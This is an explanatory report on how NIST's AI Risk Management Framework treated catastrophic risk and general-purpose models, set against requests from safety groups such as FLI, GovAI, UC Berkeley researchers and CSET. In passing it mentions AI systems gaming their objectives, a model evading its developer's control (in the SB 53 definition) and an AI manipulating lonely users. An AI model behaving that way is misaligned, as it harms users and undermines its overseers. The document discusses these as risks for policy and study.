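# How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework treats catastrophic and frontier-model risks, and what safety groups asked for

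## What the framework is, how it was drafted and who commented

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guidance document for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate companies. It had already written similarly designed frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. NIST drafted the AI RMF publicly over about eighteen months, and several groups concerned about the worst harms AI could do wrote to NIST asking it to cover catastrophic risks to society and give useful guidance on general-purpose models, which can serve many different applications.

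Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The act calls for a voluntary framework, so NIST could not write binding rules. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the AI RMF, and NIST does not inspect those that say they have adopted it. In its eight-page *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), NIST promised a catalogue of outcomes "rather than a set of one-size-fits-all requirements". It also wanted the text to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organisations could apply it under any legal regime.

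The executive summary of version 1.0 describes the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". The same text has to serve a hospital with a diagnostic tool and a laboratory about to release a chatbot. It therefore contains no thresholds, such as a model size above which a developer must run a given test. It also leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, the level of risk it is prepared to accept.

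Commenters could therefore hope, at most, for NIST to add a sentence naming a risk or an outcome that a company following the framework in good faith would have to consider. NIST was not going to issue a ban or a licensing rule. Such an addition still matters, because a company that builds its internal procedures around NIST's list can easily skip a risk that the list omits. But it affects only the organisations that choose to follow the framework.

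### The four functions, the Playbook and profiles

NIST's concept paper defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, good or bad. Under this definition, a very unlikely but enormous harm can be as great a risk as a common, small one, so the safety groups could argue about extreme cases in NIST's own terms.

Version 1.0 sorts the work of managing risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, a company that wants software to rank job applicants would start under Map by writing down who will use the ranking, who will be ranked and what could go wrong, and it may then decide not to build the software. Under Measure, it tests, for instance, how often the software marks down qualified applicants from one group. Under Manage, it acts on the results by fixing the fault, restricting the use, passing the risk to someone else or accepting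 it. Govern covers standing arrangements, such as who can stop a launch and who reviews the system a year later.

Each function divides into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories. The first category under Map is "Context is established and understood", a phrase that goes back to the concept paper. In its first subcategory, Map 1.1, the organisation understands and documents what the system is for, which laws and norms apply, and where it will run. The organisation should also consider who the users are and how the system could affect people, communities, society and the planet. NIST describes the outcome and leaves the organisation to decide how to reach it. In the concept paper, NIST wrote that the functions and their subdivisions, together called the "Core", are "not a checklist of actions to perform". It is easy to picture how Map 1.1 applies to the hiring software,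 but much harder for a model that millions of people will use in ways its developer never thought of.

The Playbook, a companion document, gives more concrete advice, with suggested actions and references for each subcategory. The draft Playbook published alongside the framework's second draft had guidance only for Map and Govern, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST released the first complete version on 30 March 2023, two months after the framework.

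A profile applies the framework to one technology, sector or use. NIST wrote the framework to apply to any use, so it puts the specifics in profiles. The second draft contained no sample profile, according to *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework*, but NIST invited readers to contribute them, with hiring and fair housing as possible subjects. The draft also described "temporal" profiles, which record how an organisation manages a risk now or how it would like to. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is the one that matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time.

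### From the request for information to version 1.0

Drafting began on 29 July 2021, when NIST (2021) published a request for information, a formal call for public input. NIST later extended the deadline to 15 September, and a workshop followed on 19–21 October. NIST issued the concept paper on 13 December and took feedback until 25 January 2022. NIST asked reviewers six questions, the last of which was "What, if anything, is missing?"

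NIST published the initial draft in March 2022, held a second workshop on 29–31 March and took comments until 29 April. According to Covington (2022), another law firm, the draft sorted the qualities of a trustworthy AI system into three classes: technical characteristics, which designers control directly and can generally measure with statistics; socio-technical characteristics, which take human judgement to assess; and guiding principles, which are broad social norms. Commenters who wanted a new idea in the framework therefore tended to propose it as an extra entry in one of these classes. GovAI, for example, asked for a new socio-technical characteristic and a new guiding principle. Version 1.0 replaced the classes with a single list of seven characteristics, so a request for a new guiding principle no longer had an obvious place in the framework, whatever NIST thought of its merits.

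NIST released the second draft on 18 August 2022 and discussed it at a workshop on 18–19 October. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) states in its opening note that the draft "reflects and incorporates the constructive feedback received", without naming the commenters. Version 1.0 followed on 26 January 2023.

Some changes made during drafting had little to do with catastrophic risk. The concept paper proposed "implementation tiers", which an organisation could use to judge whether its staff and tools were adequate for the risks it faced. Version 1.0 does not include them. The Govern function also moved from last to first. NIST had put it last in 2021 to stress that governance is continuous.

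The framework has kept its name through a recent change in federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. The "SI Report" on attacks against machine-learning systems that NIST (2026) announced in November therefore deals with the same technology as before. Dickey also explains that the order does not require agencies to rewrite old documents. A day after the order, NIST's general topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, but its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

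### Who commented

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an independent non-profit that works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. It organised the 2017 workshop that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early and widely signed set of commitments on AI. Its 2021 *Response to the request for Information* contains ten comments, each with a rationale and a suggested change. Several concern catastrophic risk or increasingly general systems.

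*Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) came from researchers in and around UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which studies how digital security problems may develop over years and decades. The response is dated 28 April, a day before the deadline.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that grew out of the University of Oxford, commented on the same draft. It wanted NIST to put more emphasis on unlikely but very severe risks and to recommend an internal audit function, which would regularly check whether using the framework had helped an organisation manage AI risks better.

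Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington, shared some of these concerns but made more moderate requests, so it makes sense to count it separately from the safety groups.

Among industry groups, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, responded at every stage from the 2021 request onwards. It filed its letter on the initial draft on the last day for comments (ITI, 2022). BSA, which represents software companies, and the US Chamber of Commerce also commented on both drafts. So did associations for car makers, medical imaging firms, property insurers and record labels.

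NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists 90 entries, though the Association for Computing Machinery appears twice under different names. Three of the entries, about 3 per cent, are from safety groups. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76 entries, and FLI and GovAI are not among them. The mix of commenters had changed by the time NIST asked for comments on the draft Generative AI Profile in April 2024, after ChatGPT had brought the subject to public attention.

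| Text open for comment | Entries | Safety groups | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial draft, 2022 | 90 | 3: FLI, GovAI, UC Berkeley | Yes |
| Second draft, 2022 | 76 | 1: UC Berkeley | Yes |
| Draft Generative AI Profile, 2024 | 82 | 10: Apollo Research, Center for AI Policy, Conjecture, Control AI, FAR AI, FLI, GovAI, METR, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, UC Berkeley | No |

The counts are rough. They leave out individuals such as Daniel Eth, an AI risk researcher who commented on both 2022 drafts in his own name. They also give every letter equal weight, though a trade association may represent dozens of companies, and a long letter with proposed wording is more useful to a drafter than a page of general approval. Still, only a very small minority of commenters in 2022 asked NIST to consider catastrophic risks. At least a dozen trade associations commented on the initial draft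 alone. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Innocence Project, which work on civil liberties and wrongful convictions, joined in the second round.

Among the companies that build frontier models, Google and Microsoft commented on both drafts, OpenAI only on the initial draft, and DeepMind only on the second. Anthropic is not listed as a commenter on either.

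### Setting a request beside the text

NIST posted both the comments and the drafts, so anyone can compare a request with the version that followed it. A request counts as adopted if the later text contains its substance, even in different words. It counts as partly adopted if the text contains a narrower or weaker version, or if the idea appears only in the Playbook, and as not adopted if nothing in the later text corresponds to it.

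In 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked NIST to add "loyalty" to its principles of trustworthy AI. FLI considers an AI system loyal to someone to the extent that it serves that person's goals and interests, so a financial adviser program that quietly favours its maker's products is disloyal to the client. None of the seven characteristics in version 1.0 is loyalty or anything close to it. FLI also asked NIST to consider running a confidential, anonymised database to which companies could report harms and near misses. NIST took up part of this request, arguably the smaller part. Version 1.0 has a subcategory under which organisations set up practices for identifying incidents and sharing information about them, but NIST created no database of its own.

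Such comparisons cannot establish that a letter caused a change. Several commenters often wanted the same thing, and NIST's staff may have thought of it themselves. In the executive summary of version 1.0, NIST also credits "many small group meetings", which have no comparable public record. Close matches in wording are better evidence, such as the striking one between FLI's 2021 letter and the concept paper's lines on catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the most direct evidence is what commenters themselves said. ITI, for instance, wrote that it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft. Omissions are even harder to interpret, because leaving an idea out does not show that anyone at NIST considered and rejected it.

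NIST seems not to have answered the comments one by one, which could have settled many of these questions. Its chronology, *AI RMF Development* (2021), mentions a brief summary of the responses to the 2021 request but no item-by-item replies at any stage. US regulators generally have to answer significant comments when they issue a binding rule, but NIST had no such duty because it was writing voluntary guidance. Readers therefore mostly have to infer its reasons for drafting the framework as it did.

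NIST's concept paper listed eight attributes that the framework should have, and these are the nearest thing to published criteria for what belonged in it. For example, the text was to be "consensus-driven", which counts against any proposal that a large bloc of commenters disliked, and written in plain language that senior executives could follow. A more telling sign is NIST's earlier warning, in its 2021 request for information, that some aspects of trustworthiness might be "not sufficiently developed for inclusion in the initial Framework". The Future of Life Institute most wanted the document to cover catastrophic risks, where the science was then most uncertain. It told NIST that it was alarmed by the warning, because "sufficiently developed" is a highly subjective test and could lead NIST to accept too much risk wherever the science was uncertain.

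## Catastrophic risk: what was added, removed and partly restored

NIST's December 2021 concept paper included two sentences on catastrophic risk that closely follow FLI's 2021 comment. NIST left them out of the initial draft three months later. In the second draft, it addressed the subject again with a different sentence, about when an organisation should stop work on an AI system. NIST kept that sentence in version 1.0 with some changes.

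### From FLI's comment to the concept paper

Jared Brown (2021), who submitted FLI's answer to the request for information, began with the difficulty of evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". Brown wanted NIST to consider the combined risk from rare but severe effects of AI systems, and to address the alignment of increasingly powerful systems, which means making sure they pursue the goals people intended.

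NIST wrote almost the same thing in the concept paper. Two twenty-word stretches of its passage match Brown's comment exactly, so someone at NIST was very probably working from FLI's text. NIST's edits mostly weakened the passage. Brown's "catastrophic or even existential risks" became "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks", which removed the mention of threats to humanity's survival and added less severe outcomes. NIST also cut both uses of "proactively" and dropped "general" from Brown's "advanced or general AI systems".

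Other groups had raised the subject too. Researchers at UC Berkeley (2021) wanted the framework to cover three broad categories of risk, one of which was global catastrophes, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked NIST to account properly for risks to society. NIST could therefore have decided to cover catastrophic risk without FLI, but it used FLI's wording.

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute (2022) thanked NIST for the passage and asked that the framework also describe a class of applications and development practices that are unacceptable no matter how a company tries to reduce their risks. Its proposed examples included AI-powered viruses and hacking tools, physical and cyber weaponry, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own abilities. The institute also asked for clear guidance on when to stop developing a system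 or refrain from deploying it.

### The initial draft and the reaction to it

NIST published the initial draft in March 2022 without the passage, and seems never to have explained the cut. The draft did contain a confusing sentence about risks with a low probability in the short term but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". In their *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, the Berkeley researchers guessed that NIST meant risks that are unlikely but would do great damage, and offered clearer wording. NIST instead removed the sentence from the next draft.

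In April, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley researchers both asked NIST to restore the concept paper's passage. The institute suggested its "re-incorporation" in version 1.0, and the Berkeley researchers quoted the passage and told NIST it could insert all of it. The researchers argued that new general-purpose models made the subject more urgent, because many applications might depend on the same model and fail together. They added that a company usually saves money by dealing with a risk early.

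CSET (2022) made a more moderate request. It pointed out that NIST briefly mentioned "societal" risks without explaining why AI in particular might pose them. CSET wanted NIST to add an argument from its first workshop that a failure in one AI system, or in several closely related systems, can affect a whole society if enough people use it. CSET did not mention catastrophe, and its argument applies just as well to lesser harms, such as those from a flawed hiring tool that most large employers use. In the main text of version 1.0, NIST comes closest to this argument when it warns that AI can increase the "speed and scale" of biases. That warning was already in the initial draft, so NIST does not seem to have adopted CSET's more general explanation.

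### Why the groups cared about unlikely events

In its April letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed six ways that seemingly small risks can become large ones. FLI defined them but gave no examples, so the ones below have been added as illustrations.

- Accumulated risk: small harms add up over time to a major one, as when a slightly unfair credit model keeps refusing loans in the same neighbourhoods for decades.
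- Accrued risk: a severe event that is unlikely in the short term becomes fairly likely over a longer period.
- Correlation risk: many users or copies of a system act in the same way at once. Thousands of trading programs built on one model might all sell on the same morning, though each had passed its own tests.
- Latent risk: a harm does not show up in training or at release, but appears later when conditions change, people find new uses or a larger model gains new abilities.
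- Compounding risk: a harm occurs only in combination with some other problem, such as a hospital's AI system giving bad advice during a power cut.
- Adversarial risk: someone searches for inputs that make the system behave harmfully, and the system is not robust enough to withstand the search.

Risk accrues over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, independent of other years. The chance of getting through thirty years safely is 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or about 0.74, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 26 per cent. A company that reviews its risks annually could judge 1 per cent tolerable thirty times in a row without ever considering the 26 per cent risk over the whole period. Real risks rarely stay constant. Engineers may learn from near misses, which would lower the yearly chance, or the system may spread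 into more critical uses, which would raise it.

Large numbers of users can have the same effect as long periods of time. Brown gave the example of a social media algorithm that recommends polarising content and harms only 0.1 per cent of the people who see it. On a service with a billion users, it would harm a million people.

FLI asked NIST to have red teams (people who deliberately look for ways a system could go wrong) search for each type of risk, both alone and in combination with the others. NIST did not include FLI's list of risk types in the framework. NIST does note in version 1.0 that some risks may be latent at first and grow as systems evolve, but the initial draft already included a similar remark.

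### An earlier NIST scale with the word "catastrophic"

The Berkeley researchers also argued that such language would not be out of place in a NIST document, because NIST had used it before. NIST's cybersecurity framework refers to a catalogue of security controls, which in turn refers to SP 800-30, a 2012 guide to risk assessment. That guide's scale for rating the severity of an event includes criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

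Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke adapted this scale for AI in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). They kept most of NIST's wording and added factors that could make the consequences severe or catastrophic for society. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) reproduces the "High" category. The added factors include failures that hit several critical services at once, bias that affects a large part of the population, and harm from badly specified goals or from the many possible uses of a general-purpose model. A footnote credits FLI for five of the six types of aggregate risk, all except the adversarial one.

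The precedent is weaker than it looks. The "High" category covers any "severe or catastrophic" effect, and its examples include major financial loss and harm to individuals involving loss of life. A single fatal accident would qualify, and so would the collapse of a national power grid. NIST was willing to use the word "catastrophic", but its scale does not distinguish a catastrophe for society from a major loss for one company.

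NIST cited the paper in its draft Playbook under Map 5.2, which then covered the likelihood and magnitude of impacts and became Map 5.1 in version 1.0. The UC Berkeley researchers thanked NIST for the citation but noted that the Playbook's explanation of this subcategory mentioned likelihood and omitted magnitude. A company following that explanation literally could have overlooked the rare, severe events that the paper was about.

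### The sentence about stopping

In the second draft of August 2022, NIST wrote that development and deployment should cease in some cases, including where "catastrophic risks are present". It did not mention aggregate risk or restore the concept paper's passage that FLI had lost. The new sentence was arguably a bigger concession than that passage, because NIST was now telling readers to stop in some cases, rather than only asking them to consider certain things. It built on the initial draft, where NIST had written that some risks raise the question of whether to build a system at all. UC Berkeley supported the new sentence and asked NIST to keep it.

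NIST did so, but reworded it for version 1.0:

| Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "In some cases" | "In cases" | The advice sounds less exceptional |
| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | A limit replaces a ranking |
| "where negative impacts are imminent" | "such as where significant negative impacts are imminent" | The conditions become examples, and minor impacts drop out |
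| "severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present" | The same | Nothing |
| "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" | The same | Nothing |
| "until risks can be sufficiently mitigated" | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" | The condition for resuming work is looser |

The change from "highest" to "unacceptable" is an improvement. Every company has a highest risk, even one that only makes spam filters, and they should not all have to stop work. The change from "mitigated" to "managed" is more worrying. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but Manage 1.3 lists "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting" as possible responses. Read literally, the new wording would let a company resume work after buying insurance or formally accepting the risk. NIST probably did not intend this, but the earlier wording was less open to that reading.

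NIST also moved the sentence from the section on risk tolerance to a new one on risk prioritisation. This is consistent with a comment on the second draft from a reviewer at the consultancy Avanade, who wrote that prioritisation "comes from risk measurement, not risk tolerance".

To apply the sentence, a company would first need to know what counts as catastrophic, and NIST does not define the word in the main text of version 1.0. None of the numbered subcategories uses it either, so staff who work through the framework outcome by outcome may never come across the advice. The nearest thing to a scale of severity is in the section on safety, where NIST writes that risks of serious injury or death call for "the most urgent prioritization". A catastrophe is presumably worse than that, but NIST does not specify by how much.

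The organisation itself decides whether to stop, so the decision often falls to people who would lose the most by stopping. NIST refers to risks that "the organization determines to be highest", and under Govern 2.3 senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who did not build the system, but they can be employees of the same company.

It is also unclear when a catastrophic risk is "present". Whether a severe harm is occurring is a question of fact, at least in principle, but a risk is only a possibility. If a catastrophic risk is present whenever a catastrophe is possible, the sentence would stop a lot of work because of remote scenarios. If it is present only when a catastrophe is likely, the sentence would not cover the improbable disasters that worried FLI and Berkeley. A sensible company would choose a probability in between, but NIST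 does not suggest one.

### What became of the other requests

NIST responded only partly to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) proposal for a class of unacceptable applications. It acknowledges that some risks are too great to run by referring to "unacceptable negative risk levels", but it names no application or technique that is always unacceptable. The sentence containing that phrase is the only guidance NIST gives on when to stop, which FLI had also wanted. FLI had also asked NIST to state that companies should not subtract a system's expected benefits from its risks and report only the balance. In version 1.0, companies document benefits and costs under separate subcategories, Map 3.1 and Map 3.2, but NIST does not warn against subtracting one from the other.

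In April, the Berkeley researchers asked NIST for example risk thresholds and suggested drawing on the draft EU AI Act, which prohibited certain uses. NIST instead renamed the initial draft's "Risk Thresholds" section "Risk Tolerance" in the second draft, and the section contains no examples in that draft or in version 1.0.

Berkeley did better with Measure 1.1 and Manage 1.3. NIST's second draft had narrowed both subcategories to the "most significant risks", and Berkeley asked it to cover all "identified risks" again. The researchers accepted that a company might only monitor many of these, but wanted that to be a deliberate decision. Under Measure 1.1 in version 1.0, a company starts with the most significant risks and documents any it will not or cannot measure, which meets most of the request. Under Manage 1.3, companies still plan responses only to risks "deemed high priority". Manage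 1.2 sets priorities partly by likelihood and available resources, so an improbable catastrophe that is expensive to address could easily rank low.

NIST was most receptive to small edits. Researchers at UC Berkeley objected that the phrase "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" could suggest testing a product after its release, and proposed "to be deployed" instead, which version 1.0 uses. NIST also copied, almost word for word, their rewrite of a sentence about tracking emergent risks. Someone at NIST evidently read Berkeley's letter line by line, which makes it less likely that the agency overlooked the request for thresholds.

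### Who should set the limit

NIST says it leaves risk tolerance to organisations because acceptable risk depends on the application, laws and norms differ between sectors, and tolerances change with the technology. These are good reasons in a framework meant for every sector, and any numerical limit chosen in 2023 might have looked badly wrong within two years.

The argument works less well for catastrophes. Version 1.0 defines risk tolerance as that of an organisation or "AI actor". A company that misjudges the risk of its product losing money bears most of the loss itself, but if it misjudges the risk of a disaster affecting millions of people, most of the loss falls on them, and nobody asked them how much risk they would accept. The second draft used "stakeholder" instead of "AI actor". That term could include the public, whereas AI actors are only those with an active role in a system's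 life. NIST seems to have replaced "stakeholder" throughout the document, so it may not have meant to exclude anyone here, but the new definition is still narrower.

NIST partly concedes the point, writing that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people have not settled how to specify risk tolerances. Some businesses also wanted more help. Avanade's reviewer thought simple guidance on establishing a risk tolerance would be more useful than this warning.

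The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not press the matter in public when version 1.0 came out. Its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) calls the framework "a global public good" and does not mention catastrophic risk. FLI still wanted clear boundaries around the use of AI, but it now looked to the leaders of institutions to set them. Most of its suggestions were ways to get organisations to apply the framework, such as having insurers offer better coverage to those that use it and governments favour them in procurement. The praise may have been partly tactical, since NIST had promised further versions and FLI had reason to stay on good terms with it.

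Later texts are more exact. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. As enacted, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. The words "foreseeable and material" partly answer the question of when a risk is "present". But the limit to single incidents excludes what FLI called accumulated risk, where no single event is large enough to count. The act also lets large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, if they publish them. It does not order anyone to stop, so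 NIST's sentence is stronger on that point, even though it is voluntary.

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity returned to their earlier request in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They propose thresholds for risks ranging from weapons to discrimination, and advise developers to adopt good thresholds now instead of waiting for perfect ones. NIST is revising the framework and could use the new version to define "catastrophic" or at least give an example.

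## General-purpose models: many uses, misuse and alignment

A company can't assess the risks of a use it hasn't thought of. NIST's 2022 drafts often referred to an AI system's intended "use" or "purpose" in the singular. That wording suits software for ranking job applicants, but not a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, some unknown to its developer.

The UC Berkeley researchers objected to the singular in their *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, and again in September. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which matches text with images. They argued that a developer with one use in mind could overlook benefits as well as harms, and could not forbid a dangerous use it had never listed.

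In September, UC Berkeley suggested that most AI systems fall into one of three categories:

- a few very large general-purpose models, such as GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E 2
- narrower applications built on such a model, such as a bank's customer service chatbot
- small stand-alone systems with a narrow purpose, such as a spam filter

(The chatbot and the spam filter are added illustrations.) Although the categories overlap when a company sells an assistant built on its own model, they still help show where NIST's approach fits. Someone at the bank knows what the chatbot is for and can work through the framework with that purpose in mind, but the developer of the underlying model often cannot.

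### One model, followed through the framework

Suppose a company trains a large language model intended for drafting office documents. Under Map 1.1, it records office workers as the users. Under Map 5.1, as worded in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), it estimates how likely and how large each effect is, based partly on "expected use". It might consider embarrassing mistakes and leaks of confidential text. Its analysis would not cover a hospital that later builds a tool on the model to summarise patients' notes, or a swindler who uses the model to write personalised scam letters.

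The gap also affects the later functions, Measure and Manage. Under Measure 2.3 the company tests the model in conditions similar to those of its deployment, so it tests on memos and emails. Leaving out one detail in twenty may be tolerable in the minutes of a meeting, but not in a list of a patient's allergies. Under Manage 2.4 someone must be able to switch off a system whose results are "inconsistent with intended use". The scam letters would be such a result, but nobody at the company is looking for them.

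The hospital can do its own analysis, and under Manage 3.2 it should monitor any pre-trained model it builds on. That would catch some of the danger to its own patients, but it would not reveal that fifty other hospitals rely on the same model and are missing the same kind of allergy. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) raised this problem in GovAI's submission, *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. They feared that a flaw in one foundation model, such as poor cybersecurity, could spread through many applications. They were unsure how large these risks were or what risk management could do about them, but they wanted NIST to add "systemic risks from foundation models" to its figure of example harms, which NIST did not do.

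NIST acknowledges in version 1.0 that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used", and that a company releasing a pre-trained model may see its risks differently from a company deploying it. NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility, but does not divide the work between them. In April, the Berkeley researchers had suggested a way to start, asking NIST to distinguish "upstream" developers, such as OpenAI for GPT-3, from the "downstream" developers who build on their models.

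### Plural uses, misuse and abuse

NIST accepted most of Berkeley's proposed changes of wording:

| Passage | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | "Intended purpose" | "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" |
| Map 2.1 | "the specific task" | "The specific tasks" |
| Security and resilience | "unexpected or adversarial use" | "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" |

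With the plural wording, a developer that follows Map 1.1 literally must now write down several purposes, and must also consider beneficial uses it did not plan. The Playbook's online entry for Map 1.1, NIST's *Map*, still begins with the singular "Intended purpose".

UC Berkeley had less success with a larger request, which was for companies to identify cases of misuse routinely, especially under Map 5.1. It offered NIST several pages of material for the Playbook. Under this proposal, a company would look for possible misuse at every major stage, from planning to decommissioning, and review the list at least about once a year. Security staff would join the product and policy teams, while marketing and sales staff would help find unplanned beneficial uses. For each misuse, the company would record whether someone could attack the AI system itself or use it to attack something else.

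That last distinction matters for the words NIST did add, because they are in a section on security and resilience, where most of the examples are attacks on the system, such as poisoning its training data or stealing the model. Schuett and Anderljung gave the example of someone using a drug-discovery system to identify new toxins. A security team could reasonably conclude that this is not its responsibility, since nobody has broken into the system and it may be working perfectly.

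GovAI therefore asked NIST to add "Misuse/Abuse" as a separate characteristic in the framework's list. It distinguished accidents, which are unintentional, from misuse, which is intentional harm by an authorised user, and abuse, which is intentional harm by an unauthorised one. NIST did not add the characteristic, and Map 5.1 does not mention misuse in version 1.0. The closest wording is in the introduction to Map, which lists "anticipating risks of the use of AI systems beyond intended use" among the benefits of consulting widely. NIST thus took up the request in part and left its more detailed advice on misuse to later documents.

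### Systems that do the wrong thing without a malicious user

A general-purpose model can also cause harm when all its users mean well. In April 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked NIST to describe the risk profile of such models and how it may change as they become more capable. FLI reasoned that the more foreseeable uses and misuses a system has, the greater the burden on whoever manages its risks. Version 1.0 of the framework does not cover these models separately and has only scattered remarks about them, mostly in an appendix.

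FLI also wanted guidance on "knowledge limits", the point beyond which a system gives unreliable answers or does something its designers never approved. A system that can detect when it has reached these limits can decline to answer or call for a person. The limit is fairly easy to define for a program that reads chest X-rays, because a picture of a knee is outside it. FLI warned that the principle might work quite differently for a model that answers questions on any subject, since such a model has no obvious limit.

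NIST took up part of this. Companies document a system's knowledge limits under Map 2.2 and show under Measure 2.6 that it can fail safely when pushed beyond them. (Berkeley took its wording about demonstrating safety before deployment from Measure 2.6.) But NIST does not explain in these outcomes how to build a system that recognises its limits, which FLI had asked for. Developers of large language models may have to document limits that they do not know how to find.

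FLI argued more fully for loyalty, which it had proposed in 2021. The company behind an AI system may have interests that conflict with the user's, and may have the motive and opportunity to manipulate that user. Human doctors, therapists and lawyers have a legal duty to put their clients first, but FLI saw nothing to stop an AI system in the same role from ignoring that duty. It conceded that transparency came closest to covering the problem, but thought it insufficient. This seems right, because a company could publish a good deal about how its AI therapist works and still design it to keep lonely people paying.

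A perfectly loyal system would help a swindler write scam letters. FLI's comparison with human professionals suggests a limit, since a lawyer's duty to a client does not extend to helping with fraud. But to adopt loyalty, NIST would have had to write down such limits.

Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI wanted a more general principle, "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions", because AI systems often maximise their reward in ways their designers did not want. They admitted that values would be hard to turn into practical requirements. They thought it would be easier to ask companies to align systems with the intentions of users or operators, and were willing to call the principle "Specification" instead.

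UC Berkeley turned the same concern into a question for the Playbook, asking what "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors" a system's objective could encourage. The standard example is a social media algorithm whose objective is to keep people engaged, which may learn to show them extremist content because it holds their attention. Researchers call it mis-specification when a system meets its objective but its designers chose the wrong one.

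NIST did not adopt the alignment principle. In the executive summary of version 1.0, NIST writes that responsible practices can help "align the decisions about AI system design" with intended aims and values. That sentence is about people's decisions, whereas GovAI was worried about the system's behaviour. NIST had some reason for caution, because nobody in 2022 had a reliable test of whether a model was aligned. Berkeley's question needs no such test, and a product team could discuss it in an afternoon. NIST does raise the same idea at the start of the Playbook's entry for Map 1.1, which warns that "highly accurate and optimized systems can cause harm", but Map has no numbered outcome in which a company examines its objective for perverse effects.

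NIST also did not adopt most of GovAI's requests about procedure. Version 1.0 does not call for an internal audit function, and Manage 1.2 does not list "optionality", the extent to which people can opt out of a system, as a reason to prioritize a risk. GovAI suggested updates every two years or as appropriate. NIST promised a formal review by 2028, though it is already revising the framework.

### Emergent properties and other AI systems

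Large models sometimes develop abilities or habits, called emergent properties, that nobody designed and that smaller versions lacked. These properties make the single-use problem worse, because a developer cannot list uses for an ability it has not discovered. NIST wrote in the opening pages of the second draft that AI systems "may exhibit emergent properties or lead to unintended consequences". In Appendix B, it described the difficulty of predicting how such properties might cause large pre-trained models to fail. UC Berkeley praised both passages and asked NIST to keep them.

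In version 1.0, NIST kept the warning about large pre-trained models in Appendix B, which explains how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, but removed the sentence in the opening pages. Appendix A also lists detecting emergent properties among the tasks of people who test systems in operation. An executive who reads only the summary will therefore miss the idea. Appendix B also lists generative AI and "off-label use" among the risks that earlier guidance handled badly. That description is fair, but version 1.0 does little to improve on the earlier guidance.

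In its letter of 29 September on the second draft, CSET (2022) asked NIST to consider adding other AIs to its list of "AI actors", because AI systems would increasingly interact and might damage each other or create new safety problems. NIST did not add them. Its definition of an AI actor covers only organisations and individuals, which makes sense if the list is meant to show who is responsible. In version 1.0, NIST does mention a system's "interactions with other AI systems" as a source of risk, but that phrase was already in the second draft.

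CSET also asked NIST to recommend a standard measure of the computing a project uses, such as FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations. A consistent measure would help companies estimate environmental costs and manage the risks of large models. This was a fairly modest way to identify the largest models in a framework without thresholds, since companies would only have to count operations. Version 1.0 mentions computational costs in Appendix B but gives no unit or method for measuring them.

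CSET's letter was more successful in asking for the framework's core to cover effects on the environment. Measure 2.12 now has companies assess the environmental impact of training and managing models. According to a notice in the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This might affect Measure 2.12, but the measure does not use the words "climate change", so NIST could keep it.

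NIST adopted two of CSET's other suggestions almost word for word. One was a sentence for Appendix B explaining that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance as data and models drift. The other was a description of senior leaders as people concerned with "the impact and sustainability of the organization as a whole".

### Whether the details belong in a profile

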